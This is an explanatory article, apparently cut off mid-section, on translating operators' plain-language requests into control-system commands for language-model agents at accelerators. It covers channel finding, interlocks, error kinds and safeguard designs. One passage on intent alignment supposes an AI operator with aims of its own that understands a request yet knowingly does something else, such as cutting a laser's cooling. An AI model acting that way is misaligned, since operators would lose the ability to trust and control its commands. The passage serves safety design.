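# Translating operator intent into machine commands in AI-operated facilities

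## What operators say and what machines accept

Operators supervise particle accelerators, chemical plants and power stations, keeping them working and deciding what they should do next. They talk about goals (a steadier beam, a purer product) and symptoms (a pump that keeps tripping). The equipment accepts only a number written to a named signal, or a program that writes such numbers. Engineers have begun to translate between the two with AI operators, which are agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. An AI operator turns an operator's words into queries or commands to the control system. A command can be valid for the machine and still not be what the operator meant.

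At a synchrotron light source such as the Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, electrons circulate in a ring and give off X-rays for experiments. They travel in a pipe that pumps keep almost empty of gas, and pass through an undulator, a row of magnets that makes them wiggle and radiate. An ordinary request from an operator might be "check the vacuum near the undulator and lower the pressure if it is high". An experienced colleague could act on that sentence alone, but no device on the ring can accept it.

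### The control stack

The lowest layer of any control system consists of sensors, which measure, and actuators, which change something. In a vacuum system, the sensors are gauges and the actuators are pumps and valves. *Vacuum Controls and Diagnostics* (Pigny and Rocha, 2020) describes the layers above these at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Away from the radiation of the tunnel, dedicated controllers power the gauges and pumps, and programmable logic controllers (PLCs) supervise those controllers. A PLC is an industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a short, repeating cycle. Above the PLCs, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system archives the values and displays them to people.

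Many accelerators use EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, for this supervisory work. EPICS is a set of software tools that joins tens or hundreds of computers into one control system. Its basic unit, according to the EPICS documentation, is the record, an object with a unique name and a set of fields. A record for an analog input converts a raw count from an electronics card into units that people use. In one of the documentation's examples, the record converts a count of 4095 into 175 pounds per square inch. A named signal that software can read or write is a channel, which accelerator physicists call a process variable, or PV.

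A setpoint is the value a device should reach, and a readback is the value it reports. In a simple control loop, the operator enters a setpoint, and software repeatedly compares it with the readback and adjusts an output to shrink the difference. Model predictive control (MPC), a more elaborate method common in chemical plants, uses a model of the process to predict the results of different series of adjustments. It picks the series that best serves a stated objective within stated constraints, makes the first adjustment, and then repeats the calculation.

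An interlock works independently of the operator, blocking an action or shutting equipment down when a value reaches a limit. *LCLS-II Accelerator Vacuum Control System Design, Installation and Checkout*, by Saraf, Karimian and colleagues, describes the interlocks on a new accelerator at SLAC, a laboratory in California. If the pressure near a gate valve rises past a fixed level, a PLC closes the valves at both ends of that section to confine the problem. In the cleanest parts of the machine, at least two of three sensors must report a fault first, so that an electrical glitch does not shut a valve. Another system receives the status of the valves and keeps the beam from striking a closed one.

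### From the request to a command

An operator who asks for the "vacuum" presumably wants a pressure, but no signal is named "vacuum", and the gauges for very low pressures do not measure pressure directly. In the Penning gauge that Pigny and Rocha describe, a high voltage ignites a discharge in the remaining gas, and the electronics calculate the pressure p from the ion current I through the relation I = K·p^m. The exponent m lies between 1 and 1.4, depending on the gauge's design. A tenfold rise in current therefore means a tenfold rise in pressure if m is 1, but only a roughly fivefold rise if m is 1.4. Where a control system offers both current and pressure as channels, an agent that picks the current returns a different quantity from the one the operator presumably wanted.

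The system must then choose a device. "Near the undulator" does not specify which gauges to use, and some gauges there may not cover the relevant pressures. A Pirani gauge, which measures pressure by the heat that gas carries away from a wire, covers 1000 down to 10^-4 mbar. When it reads the bottom of its scale, the pressure could be anything below that. A Penning gauge covers 10^-5 down to 10^-11 mbar, the range in which a storage ring's beam pipe normally operates. Ion pumps, which remove gas using an electrical discharge similar to the one in a Penning gauge, can also serve as gauges because the current they draw depends on the pressure.

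Then the agent has to find the channel and decide whether to read it or write to it. *From Natural Language to Control Signals* (Hellert, Agladze and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent accelerator project whose channel names end in SP for setpoint, RB for readback or CMD for command. The agent must match "Check current vacuum pressure" to a name ending in RB and "set vacuum setpoint" to one ending in SP. Choosing between reading and writing looks easy when the names are this orderly.

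Translating a request into a setpoint change is harder than it looks, because "setpoint" can mean a threshold rather than a target. In the vacuum system that Saraf and colleagues describe, a gauge's set point is the pressure at which the interlock trips. A device library from pcdshub, written for instruments at SLAC, lists an ion-pump channel ending in AT_VAC_SP, "at vacuum set point", whose name suggests that it is also a threshold. A separate channel, HV_SW, switches on the pump's high voltage. If an agent responded to "lower the pressure" by writing a smaller number to the vacuum setpoint, the pumps would run exactly as before. If the number belonged to an interlock, the valves would now close at a lower pressure than the engineers had chosen, and might close at once. The operator would then lose the beam, even though the command used an existing name and a number within range.

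The condition "if it is high" needs a number that the request doesn't give. EPICS records have two upper alarm limits, HIGH and HIHI, and an agent could reasonably take "high" to mean above the lower one. The operator might equally mean higher than yesterday, in which case the agent would need the archived readings. The number also depends on the units, since some laboratories use mbar and others use torr, and one torr is about 1.33 mbar. Pigny and Rocha put the uncertainty of a Penning gauge at around 50%, so a displayed value of 2×10^-9 mbar is consistent with a true pressure anywhere from 1×10^-9 to 3×10^-9 mbar.

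To lower a pressure that really is high, the agent has to use the inputs each pump accepts. An ion pump takes a high voltage and a titanium sublimation pump takes a heating current, typically 40 amperes; neither takes a pressure. The heating current evaporates titanium onto the surrounding walls, where the fresh film captures reactive gases. A turbomolecular pump, which works like a very fast fan, requires steps in a fixed order. The primary pump starts first, the turbomolecular pump starts once the primary pump is running properly, and the valve to the beam pipe opens only when the turbomolecular pump is up to speed. At CERN a PLC handles this sequence, but an agent that operated the valves one by one would have to know it.

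Switching off the beam would also lower the pressure and satisfy every word of the request, but no operator would want that. *Vacuum System for the LBL Advanced Light Source (ALS)* (Kennedy, Henderson and Meneghetti, 1989) explains that photons from the beam release gas when they hit the absorbers, so less beam means less gas for the sublimation pumps directly underneath to remove. But everyone using the X-rays would lose them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) reports that any beam interruption at the ALS means 30 minutes or more of lost time, with dozens of experiments running at once. The operator did not say "and keep the beam" because everyone in a control room already understands that.

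Finally, the agent must decide when to stop. "No longer high" could mean just under the limit or well under it. EPICS alarms have a deadband, so that a value hovering at the limit does not set off repeated alarms. In the documentation's example, an alarm that comes on at 30 volts clears only once the value has dropped to 20. If the pressure has not moved after some minutes, the pump may be slow, the pipe may have a leak, or the command may have had no effect. At LCLS-II, for example, an EPICS command opens a valve only if someone has put that valve in remote mode. The pressure may also never have been high, since radiation can induce currents in gauge cables that look like pressure spikes, and pumping will not remove those.

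### Why people find the mapping hard

Experienced operators make most of these choices without noticing them. New operators cannot, and the names do not help much. The ALS control system exposes more than 230,000 process variables, of which about 10,000 count as key in the software layer its physicists normally use. Vacuum equipment has especially many channels. In the recent project with the orderly names, each vacuum device has around 150, because one controller serves several gauges or pumps and most settings appear two or three times, as setpoint, readback or command.

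Channel names at the ALS have accumulated over more than 40 years. Old software required short, fixed-length names. At a small free-electron laser in Santa Barbara, for example, the setpoint for the terminal voltage is TMVST. Newer subsystems have more descriptive names, but engineers rarely rename older channels because they want to maintain compatibility. The ALS database has a field for describing each channel, but Hellert and colleagues report in their paper on channel finding that the descriptions are sparse and often out of date. The rest of the information is in configuration files, wikis and personal notes, or is known by specialists who may not be on shift.

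EPICS does not fill this gap and was not designed to. It has no central name server. GSI's *Overview of the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System* explains that software locates a channel by broadcasting its name over the network. This avoids a single point of failure, but it works only if the name is already known. EPICS also does not account for local quirks. For example, its *Ion Pump Controllers* page warns that one firmware version of a certain pump controller reports its set-point status inverted, so that yes means no.

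### Two gulfs

The psychologist Donald Norman gave this problem its standard description in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), decades before language models. He wrote that people hold their goals in psychological variables, while a machine has physical ones. In his example, a bather cares about the temperature and total flow of the water, but the taps control the rates of hot and cold water. To make the bath hotter without changing the flow, the bather has to turn both taps at once.

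Norman calls the distance from a person's goal to physical action the gulf of execution, and the distance from the machine's state back to that goal the gulf of evaluation. The vacuum request involves both. Carrying out "lower the pressure" means turning a goal into a voltage on a particular pump, while carrying out "check the vacuum" means turning an ion current into a judgement about whether the vacuum is fine. The two depend on each other because a wrong reading leads to a wrong action, and only another reading can show whether an action worked.

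He also shows how one vague intention becomes a series of precise ones. A writer who wants a letter to look better decides to use block paragraphs, replaces one formatting code with another in the source file, and then has to print the letter again to see whether it looks better. At each step, a different choice could also have been faithful to the first intention. If the result is disappointing, the fault may lie at any level, including the original diagnosis. Delay makes the fault harder to find, because by the time the writer sees the result, they may have forgotten exactly what they did or why.

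Norman describes two ways to bridge the gulfs. Designers can move the system closer to the user, as they did with the single-lever tap, or users can move closer to the system through training. A language-model agent is an odd case of moving the system closer, because it leaves the controls as they are and operates them on the user's behalf. The operator no longer has to make the intermediate choices and, as a result, may never see them.

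### What a language-model agent adds, and what it lacks

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop with tools. The model outputs a structured request, such as a search for a channel or a call for archived data. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next request or a final answer.

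A user at the ALS asked the facility's AI agent in plain English to look up the range over which the gap of each insertion device (the undulators and similar magnets) had moved in the past three days. The agent was then to move each device through that range and back while measuring beam size, and plot the result. It drew up a plan, found the channels, fetched the archived data and wrote the scripts that ran the scan. By default, a script that writes to the machine needs the operator's approval. Hellert and colleagues say that preparing such an experiment by hand would typically take several hours, and that the agent cut this to a few minutes. This is their own estimate for a single task, but it seems plausible.

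Unlike older control-room software, the model lets operators use their own words, so nobody has to learn a command language. It can also combine tools in an order that no programmer set in advance, and write a program where no tool exists.

But the user had already supplied the values, the order and the stopping point. The request specified 30 points for each sweep, a 5-second wait after each move, and five measurements at 5 per second at a named beamline. The agent mostly had to find the channels and write the code. The vacuum request includes almost none of this detail. Success with a request as detailed as the first is good evidence that an agent can save a lot of typing and searching, but rather weak evidence that it can fill in what an operator leaves out.

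The model lacks knowledge of the particular facility. It may have learned from textbooks how an ion pump works, but the wikis, personal notes and habits of one control room are mostly absent from its training data, and some of that knowledge was never written down. When developers at the ALS first let an agent search the raw channel database, it fell back on broad, overlapping queries because the channel names and descriptions gave it too little information. Engineers can supply part of what is missing, for instance by giving the model a curated list of channels to choose from. Without such help, the model will still produce an answer, and a plausible channel name looks much the same whether it is right, wrong or nonexistent.

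## What it means for a translation to preserve intent

A machine can accept a command that the operator didn't intend, so we need to define a correct translation by what the operator meant as well as by what the machine accepts.

### A definition

A machine state, s, includes every temperature, valve position and setpoint in the facility, whether or not a sensor reports it. Let A map each state s to a description A(s) in the operator's terms, such as "cooling water at 22 degrees, everything running". Many states share one description, because the operator does not care whether a valve is 41% or 42% open.

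A goal g is a condition on descriptions. A translator T turns g into commands T(g), and running those commands from s leaves the machine in a new state s′. The definition also needs two sets. P contains the starting states that the operator would consider possible, and U contains the features of the description that the operator expects to stay as they are. T preserves the intent behind g if, for every s in P:

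A(s′) satisfies g, and u(A(s′)) = u(A(s)) for every feature u in U.

To preserve intent, the commands must take the machine from any state the operator would consider possible to one the operator would recognise as the goal. They must also leave unchanged everything the operator expected to stay the same.

A plant also changes without commands, as when a fan speeds up because the weather warms. The equals sign should therefore mean that each feature in U matches, within some tolerance, what it would have been without the command. The definition also covers only the final state, so commands that chilled the water to 5 degrees and then let it return to 18 would satisfy it. When the intermediate states matter, the conditions must apply to them too.

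### Related ideas in computer science

Computer scientists have a well-developed theory for comparing a detailed system with a simpler description of it. *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) introduces it with a digital clock. If someone covers the minutes with tape, the clock becomes an hour clock. Most ticks then change nothing visible, and the rest advance the hour by one, as an hour clock should.

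The tape is a simple refinement mapping. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) defines this as a mapping from the states of a lower-level specification to the states of a higher-level one. It must turn steps into steps, and every behaviour that the lower level allows into one that the higher level allows. Engineers use it to prove that the lower level correctly implements the higher. The method covers safety requirements (what must never happen) and liveness requirements (what must eventually happen), so it applies to how a system reaches a result as well as to the result itself. Here, A is the mapping, the plant is the lower level, and the operator's wishes are the higher level. However, Abadi and Lamport assume two written specifications, whereas an operator supplies one sentence.

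Causal abstraction applies a similar idea to models of cause and effect. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) starts from a condition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a year earlier. Given a low-level intervention, such as opening a valve, we can work out its low-level effects and then describe the result in high-level terms. Or we can first redescribe the intervention in high-level terms ("cool the water") and then work out its effects in the high-level model. The condition is that both methods give the same result for every intervention the model allows.

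Beckers and Halpern consider this condition too loose, partly because it compares probabilities, and a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between the models. Similarly, an average over starting states can hide the fact that a translator fails from rare ones, so the definition above covers every state in P.

They also warn against merging variables that act differently. If two settings of X, Y and Z have the same sum but different consequences, a model that keeps only the sum loses the information needed to predict those consequences. Operators' words often merge variables in this way. "Cooling water", for example, covers both the water going out to the equipment and the warmer water coming back.

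Another of their examples concerns 99 voters, whom the high-level model puts into three groups. Running an advertisement makes sense in both models, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the high-level model. Plants have many such low-level interventions, such as retuning one valve's controller. An operator who saw that command would find it hard to say whether they had intended it.

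The set U raises an old difficulty in AI called the frame problem. A full description of an action has to include everything the action does not change. For a command to one channel at the ALS, the description would have to mention every other channel in the facility. The usual shortcut is to assume that nothing changes unless a rule specifies that it does. This works badly for a cooling circuit, where closing one branch alters the flow in the rest. Even a complete list of the physical changes would not show which ones the operator would object to.

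### A constructed example: the cooling water

In an invented example, a chiller sends water around a loop to a rack of power supplies and a laser. The supply water leaves the chiller at 22 °C, and the return water comes back at 27 °C. The operator says, "Bring the cooling water down to 18 degrees." Suppose they mean the supply water, and also expect the power supplies and laser to stay cooled and the pipes to stay dry. Moisture in the room condenses on anything colder than 14 °C.

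The obvious translation writes 18 to the supply setpoint. The supply falls to 18, the return settles at 23, and nothing else changes. This preserves intent as long as the chiller can bring the supply down to 18 from every state in P. On a hot afternoon, the supply might not fall below 20. If the operator considers hot afternoons possible, the translation does not meet the definition, although it does no damage. A translator that predicted this and declined the request would not meet the definition either, since it would not reach the goal, so it is fairer to apply the definition only to requests that a translator accepts.

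Now suppose the AI operator writes 18 to the return setpoint instead. The controller cools the supply water until the return water reaches 18 degrees. Because the water still warms by 5 degrees between supply and return, the supply is then at 13. The goal is not met and the pipes start to drip, even though a screen in the control room shows cooling water at 18.0 degrees.

An engineer who tested the translation during a shutdown would not notice this mistake. The rise in temperature around the loop is ΔT = Q/(ṁc), where Q is the heat the equipment gives off per second, ṁ the mass of water flowing per second and c the specific heat capacity of water. At 10 kilograms per second, a 5-degree rise corresponds to about 210 kilowatts. With half that heat, the rise is 2.5 degrees and the supply settles at 15.5 degrees. With the equipment off, there is no rise and the supply settles at 18 degrees,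 as the operator wanted.

On the hot afternoon, an AI operator might instead bring the supply temperature down to 18 by closing the valve to the laser, which leaves the chiller less heat to remove. The condition g holds, so a check on the supply temperature alone would pass this translation, but it fails on U because the laser has lost its cooling. Switching off the beam to improve the vacuum is the same kind of solution.

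Whether the same command on the same machine is correct depends on what the operator meant by "cooling water". For an operator used to plants that control the return temperature, writing 18 to the return setpoint may be correct, and writing it to the supply setpoint leaves the return water 5 degrees too warm.

### Kinds of error

Translations can go wrong in at least seven ways:

| Kind of error | Example, for the request about 18 degrees |
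|---|---|
| Wrong referent | The AI operator writes 18 to the return setpoint, or to the loop next door. |
| Read taken for write | The operator asks whether the water is at 18, and the AI operator sets it to 18. |
| Wrong unit or mode | The controller works in Fahrenheit, or is in a mode where 18 means a valve 18% open. |
| Wrong strength of constraint | The operator would have accepted 18.5, but the AI operator shuts down equipment to hold 18.0. |
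| Wrong scope | The change applies to every loop in the building, or stays in place after tonight's run. |
| Wrong order | The AI operator stops the old chiller before the new one is running. |
| Missing unstated condition | The water reaches 18 because the laser no longer gets any. |

Constraints vary in strength. A controller may never cross a hard constraint, but it may cross a soft one at a penalty. A translation can mistake either kind for the other. For example, a controller that treats a temperature band as a soft constraint may leave the band to save energy when the operator considered it fixed.

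These kinds of error overlap. Writing to the return setpoint uses the wrong referent, and the dripping pipes show that the translation also ignored an unstated condition. The errors also differ in how soon anyone would notice them. If the controller reads 18 as Fahrenheit, the setpoint becomes nearly 8 °C below freezing, which would probably set off an alarm within minutes. A temporary setting that nobody reverses could last for months. Steps carried out in the wrong order may leave no trace in the final state. Wrong referents have killed people, as in the 1995 crash near Cali, where a flight computer accepted a radio beacon that the crew had not meant.

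### A mode error: Air Inter 148

On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in the dark about a minute after starting its final descent. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute at approach speed. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

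The autopilot could follow either an angle or a vertical speed. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a separate button switched between them. One click of the knob meant 0.1 degrees in one mode and 100 feet per minute in the other. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Airbus A320-111*, the window showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33" and a descent angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". The digits were about three times the size of the letters that indicated the mode.

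Investigators never established for certain what happened, but they judged two explanations "quite probable". In one, the crew believed the autopilot was in angle mode, either because they forgot to switch or because they pressed a similar button nearby. In the other, the captain knew he was in vertical-speed mode and dialled in 33 because he remembered that number from the briefing. The investigators thought an equipment fault "not very probable". Both human explanations fit the definition, because the autopilot accepted the number the captain had in mind and carried it out accurately, but the result was not what anyone wanted.

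The feedback did little to expose the mistake. Pilots learn to check each selection on the main flight display, but on this aircraft the display did not show the selected angle or vertical speed. The guidance bars show how the flight path compares with the command. Because the aircraft was following its command exactly, the bars were centred, which pilots read as a sign that all is well. The vertical-speed indicator should have been amber for the last 40 seconds. With 28 seconds left, the captain extended the airbrakes, apparently because he had noticed the speed increasing, but he does not seem to have asked why.

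The crew had other problems. Both pilots were new to the A320, they were busy lining up with the runway, they communicated poorly, and the aircraft had no ground-proximity alarm. The Commission of Investigation found that many pilots made this kind of error in training, though it did not claim that the controls alone had caused the crash. From reported incidents, it estimated that such an error went unnoticed for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours. The Commission's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993) notes that French authorities warned airlines about the two modes within a month. The manufacturer later changed the window to show four digits, so that "-33" became "-3300". This made the two meanings look different without giving pilots any new information.

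### Where the definition stops helping

In a working control room, nobody has written down A. Alarm limits and channel descriptions record parts of it, and the rest is habit, which may differ between shifts. Nobody states a full goal either. The operator in the example would never have thought to mention the laser, and might have left it out even if asked to list everything that should stay unchanged.

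The real starting state may also lie outside P, for example if a pump failed an hour ago and the operator has not heard. A translation could then meet the definition and still cause damage. Software that tests translations also needs some version of A, and a mistake in that version would be as hard to see as a mistake in the translation itself. The definition can therefore settle constructed cases, where we stipulate what the operator meant, but in real cases it mainly helps to locate a disagreement.

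The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the danger in unstated goals long before machines could take orders in English. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production. Wiener compares such machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. He writes that when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work together and the communication of their purpose is incomplete, we must expect unsatisfactory results.

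Wiener's best-known warning is that if we can't interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." By that reasoning, a cooling loop that takes minutes to respond should be more forgiving than a missile, because operators have time to intervene. But Wiener adds that the power to intervene is not enough without the information to know when it is needed. He compares the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs. The crew of Air Inter 148 could have levelled off at almost any point in the descent, but they didn't know that they needed to.

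### Misunderstanding an instruction and not following it

A system that is trying to help can still issue a wrong command. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He used the more specific term "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns the AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them is aligned in Christiano's sense, even if the employer prefers oranges.

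Intent alignment and the preservation of intent are therefore separate properties. An AI operator that writes 18 to the return setpoint in good faith is intent aligned, but its translation still fails. Conversely, a system with aims of its own could translate every request perfectly as long as doing so served those aims.

An operator can, in principle, tell misunderstanding from disobedience by explaining what they meant and seeing whether the system changes its command. A system that has misunderstood will correct itself, so clearer channel names and well-timed questions to the operator should reduce its errors. An aligned system would also try to ask such questions, though Christiano points out that it may misjudge when one is worth the interruption. These measures help little with a system that understands the request and does something else, because it already has the information. Interlocks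 and other protections that work regardless of motive matter more for that kind of system.

An AI operator might close the laser's valve because it did not know that anyone was using the laser, or because it knew and put the temperature first. The command is the same either way, so the control system's log will not show which happened. Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and finds "what H wants", where H is the operator, even more of a problem than "trying". But most of the difficulties in this subject arise even with a perfectly willing translator, because it may still not know which temperature the operator had in mind.

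### Five views on making translation safe

Engineers and researchers disagree about which safeguard to rely on most. Some would let the model choose only from names and functions that exist, so that it cannot invent a command. Others would have it translate the goal into an objective with constraints and let a controller find the commands. A third group would have it write a control program, which other software then verifies against a specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour. A fourth would have it show the operator its plan and wait for approval before anything moves. A fifth would deny language models write access, so that they could read values from the control system but only people and conventional software could change them.

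## First view: let the model choose only from names and functions that exist

Supporters of the first view want to stop language models from inventing channel names. They give the model a list of channels or functions that engineers have checked, and software rejects any output not on the list. The model still has to work out which entry the operator meant.

The main advantage of this guarantee is that it does not depend on the quality of the model. A closed list rules out invented names even if the model is small, error-prone or adversarial, whereas using a better model only makes them less frequent. The list also limits the damage a bad translation can do. If no listed function opens a particular valve, no request will open it. Engineers can also review fifty functions one by one, but they cannot review every program a model might write.

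Chemical engineers had this idea long before language models existed. Batch plants make products such as paints and medicines in separate lots, and many of them follow ISA-88, a standard from the 1990s. Control engineers program each piece of equipment with a set of phases, such as filling a tank, heating it or stirring it. A process engineer then writes a recipe that calls these phases in order and supplies the quantities and temperatures. The process engineer never sends commands directly to a valve, and a new product usually needs only a new recipe. An AI operator that builds its plans from phases does the same job as the process engineer.

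*Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (Chan, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern system that works much like this. A beamline is a station where researchers use the X-rays from a ring. At this one, the agent composes experiments from "capabilities" such as scanning a motor or aligning a sample. Each capability has a description of its parameters and their permitted ranges, and separate code that carries it out on the local equipment. "Move the sample up by 1 mm" may involve a different motor or unit at another beamline, but the model doesn't need those details. The agent never writes to EPICS itself. It submits its plan to a queue server, which checks the plan against the beamline's limits.

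The same system restricts numbers as well as names. An element's absorption edges are the energies at which it suddenly absorbs X-rays much more strongly. The agent looks these up in a reference database instead of relying on the model's memory. When a user asks for a scan of manganese at 25 keV, the agent proposes the correct edge, at about 6.5 keV. Chan and colleagues report that preparing a scan of several elements took an experienced user about 4 minutes with direct commands and took the agent about 1 minute. These demonstrations on a real beamline don't measure how often the agent makes mistakes.

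### What models know without a list

A closed list would matter less if models could name channels reliably without one. Wu, De Chant and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating In-Context Learning for Advanced Light Source EPICS Process Variable Prediction* (2026). They collected 101 requests in operators' jargon, and experts at the Advanced Light Source supplied the correct channel names. Some requests have several answers; "List the sector 11 ion pump pressures" has six. For each request, they gave the model the other 100 requests with their answers, then had it write the channel names without search tools or step-by-step reasoning.

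The test covered 27 models from eight providers. The published results list 17 of them, and 13 of those have scores for naming channels. The best, GPT-5, gave exactly the right set of names for 42.6% of requests. In an easier version, the prompt also contained the fragments that make up the correct names, in alphabetical order. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in that version, 87.1%. But nobody could supply those fragments without already knowing the answer, so the 42.6% score better indicates how models would do in a control room without a list.

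Many of GPT-5's wrong answers must have looked nearly right, because its names averaged 0.775 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 even though more than half of its answers were wrong. Changing one digit in SR04C___SHD2___AM00, a correct name from the test, leaves a similarity of about 0.95, but the new name may belong to the same kind of device in another sector of the ring. Operators would find such an error harder to spot than a nonsensical name.

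In a second task, Wu and colleagues gave the models 139 fragments of ALS names and asked which ones appear next to each other in real names. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, but only 28% of the pairs it proposed were real, and it found 34% of the real pairs. Newer models may do better, but a model cannot work out a laboratory's private naming habits from general knowledge.

### Four ways to find a channel

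Hellert and colleagues call the task of finding the channels that match an ordinary description "semantic channel finding". They describe four methods and test them at several facilities. One method appears three times in the table because they tested it under different conditions.

| Method | Where | Channels | Model | Test queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary in the prompt | Free-electron laser, UC Santa Barbara | About 300 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | Over 90% correct |
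| Fixed tree | New accelerator project | 1,230 | Not stated | Not stated | No accuracy given |
| Exploration of structured addresses | DESY, Hamburg | Several accelerators | gpt-oss:120b | 60 | 58 correct |
| Exploration of the raw database | ALS | More than 230,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Abandoned: about $1 and 10–20 seconds a query |
| Exploration of the middle layer | ALS | About 10,000 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 104 | 93% correct |
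| Ontology | Small parts of CEBAF and the ALS | Not stated | A local model | None | Feasibility only |

The simplest method, the **dictionary**, puts the whole list of channels in the prompt. At Santa Barbara, the developers first gave every address a readable name, so that TMVST became TerminalVoltageSetPoint. A language model drafted these names from old descriptions. When a request arrives, the model splits it into parts ("pressure and temperature" becomes two searches) and matches each part against the full dictionary. Ordinary software then checks the chosen names against the database, and the model tries again if one does not exist. This takes 2 to 3 seconds.

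The developers consider the method suitable for up to about 1,000 channels. A score above 90% on 30 queries means at most two failures, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to 98%. The readable names are also a weak point. If the model attached a misleading name to a real address, the database check would not catch the error, because the address exists.

**Fixed tree.** A larger facility can arrange its channels in a tree. In the accelerator project, which the company Cosylab worked on, the tree has six levels: system, subsystem, device, subdevice, signal and suffix. At each level, software shows the model the existing branches and accepts only those as answers. If the request covers several branches, the search follows each one. The software then joins the choices into a channel name and checks it. Some searches can stop early because the information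 applies to a whole device rather than a signal below it, as with a power supply's firmware version.

The search needs four to six calls to the model whether the facility has 1,000 channels or 10,000. It also makes invented names impossible at every step, which makes it the strictest form of the first view. But if the model chooses the wrong branch near the top, every channel it can then reach is real but wrong. How often this happens is unknown, because the paper's abstract claims 90–97% accuracy for its implementations as a group and the paper gives no separate figure for this one.

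In **exploration**, the agent decides what to look up next from what it has just found. DESY's control system, which runs the 3-kilometre European XFEL, has addresses in four parts: facility, device, location and property. The agent lists the facilities and picks one, then does the same for each of the other parts. To speed this up, a search that tolerates inexact spelling returns the five best-scoring addresses, and the agent accepts one if it fits the request. If none fits, the agent goes back to building the address part by part. Looking up an address took about eight rounds on average. Some of the 60 test queries had more than one acceptable answer, because several services provide the same data.

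This method depends on meaningful names, which is why the agent that searched the raw ALS database struggled. Hellert and colleagues write that its final answers were "often reasonable", so the attempt failed mainly because it was too expensive and slow. Each request for a channel cost a dollar and took up to 20 seconds, which is impractical for a control room.

The developers then had the agent search the MATLAB Middle Layer, the software layer that ALS physicists normally use, which sorts its channels into consistent families of devices. Before the search, software finds keywords in the request and adds only the relevant worked examples to the prompt, such as examples about booster magnets for a question about them. The agent has seven tools, which can list and filter channels but cannot send commands to the machine. Fifteen accelerator physicists helped write the 104 test queries.

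This case provides the best evidence for the first view. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93% on the middle layer, but in the test by Wu and colleagues the same model scored only 37.6% when it had to write ALS names from examples. The two tests used different procedures and scoring, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the organised list and the tools for searching it. The drawback is that the middle layer contains only about 4% of the facility's channels, and the agent cannot reach the others.

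**Ontology.** An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a facility and how they are related. It might record that a quadrupole is a kind of magnet and that each magnet has a setpoint and a readback. The model translates the operator's question into SPARQL, a standard query language for this sort of data, and a database runs the query. A query for all magnet setpoints then includes the quadrupoles, whatever their channels are called. The developers used the same ontology to describe one small section of the ALS and one of CEBAF, an accelerator in Virginia, and a single query worked at both.

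An ontology could help with the vacuum "setpoint" that is actually an interlock threshold. Engineers could record a threshold and a target as different relations, even if both channel names end in SP. With an ontology, however, the model writes a query instead of choosing from a list, and it can write a valid query for the wrong thing. The paper doesn't measure how often that happens. Hellert, Sulc and colleagues called this method and three others "mature" in a May 2026 talk, *Bridging the Gap Between Control Systems and Natural Language*. The conference programme lists no accompanying paper, so the published evidence for the ontology is still the two small trials.

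### Forty-seven functions at a beamline

Finding the right channel is only part of running an experiment. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual commissioning of the Korea Light Source Hard X-ray Nanoprobe beamline*, apply the first view to whole actions. Their beamline will not receive its first X-rays until 2029, so they tested the system on a simulation, with three pieces of real equipment connected on a test network. Users can make requests in Korean, English or Japanese, and every request passes through seven layers:

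1. Software picks out chemical elements and energies, and guesses the type of request.
2. A language model turns the request into a list of function calls.
3. Software matches the calls to 47 registered functions, repairs near misses and deletes invented functions.
4. If the list is empty, the model tries once more.
5. Software removes any action outside the beamline's range of 5–25 keV.
6. Software checks the arguments of each function and which motors it may use.
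7. On real hardware, software blocks measurements until the user confirms that a sample is in place.

The third layer also changes valid plans. If the user asked only for a new energy, the layer deletes any scan that the model added. If the new energy differs from the old one by 1 keV or more, it inserts a full alignment of the beamline. These rules go beyond checking that functions exist, because they are based on what the designers believe a user would want. Those beliefs are probably right most of the time.

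The recommended model, Qwen3-32B, passed 224 of 228 automated tests, or 98.2%. Two experienced beamline scientists then judged whether each of the same 228 responses would give a correct and complete result on a real beamline. On average, they accepted 67.3%. Seo and colleagues call this gap the central practical finding of their evaluation.

Part of the gap arises because the two experts disagreed on a third of the responses. Given the request "set it up for Fe XAFS" (a measurement of how iron absorbs X-rays), one expert wanted the system to load the settings and wait, while the other wanted it to start the scan. But the published percentages imply that both experts rejected about 36 responses, or 16% of the total. The automated tests failed only four, so they missed most of the responses that both experts considered unacceptable.

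The comparison covers only two experts and one simulated beamline, but it tests the first view directly because the pipeline had already removed functions that did not exist and energies that were out of range. Missing parameters, poor choices and different readings of the same words remained.

### An existing name can be the wrong one

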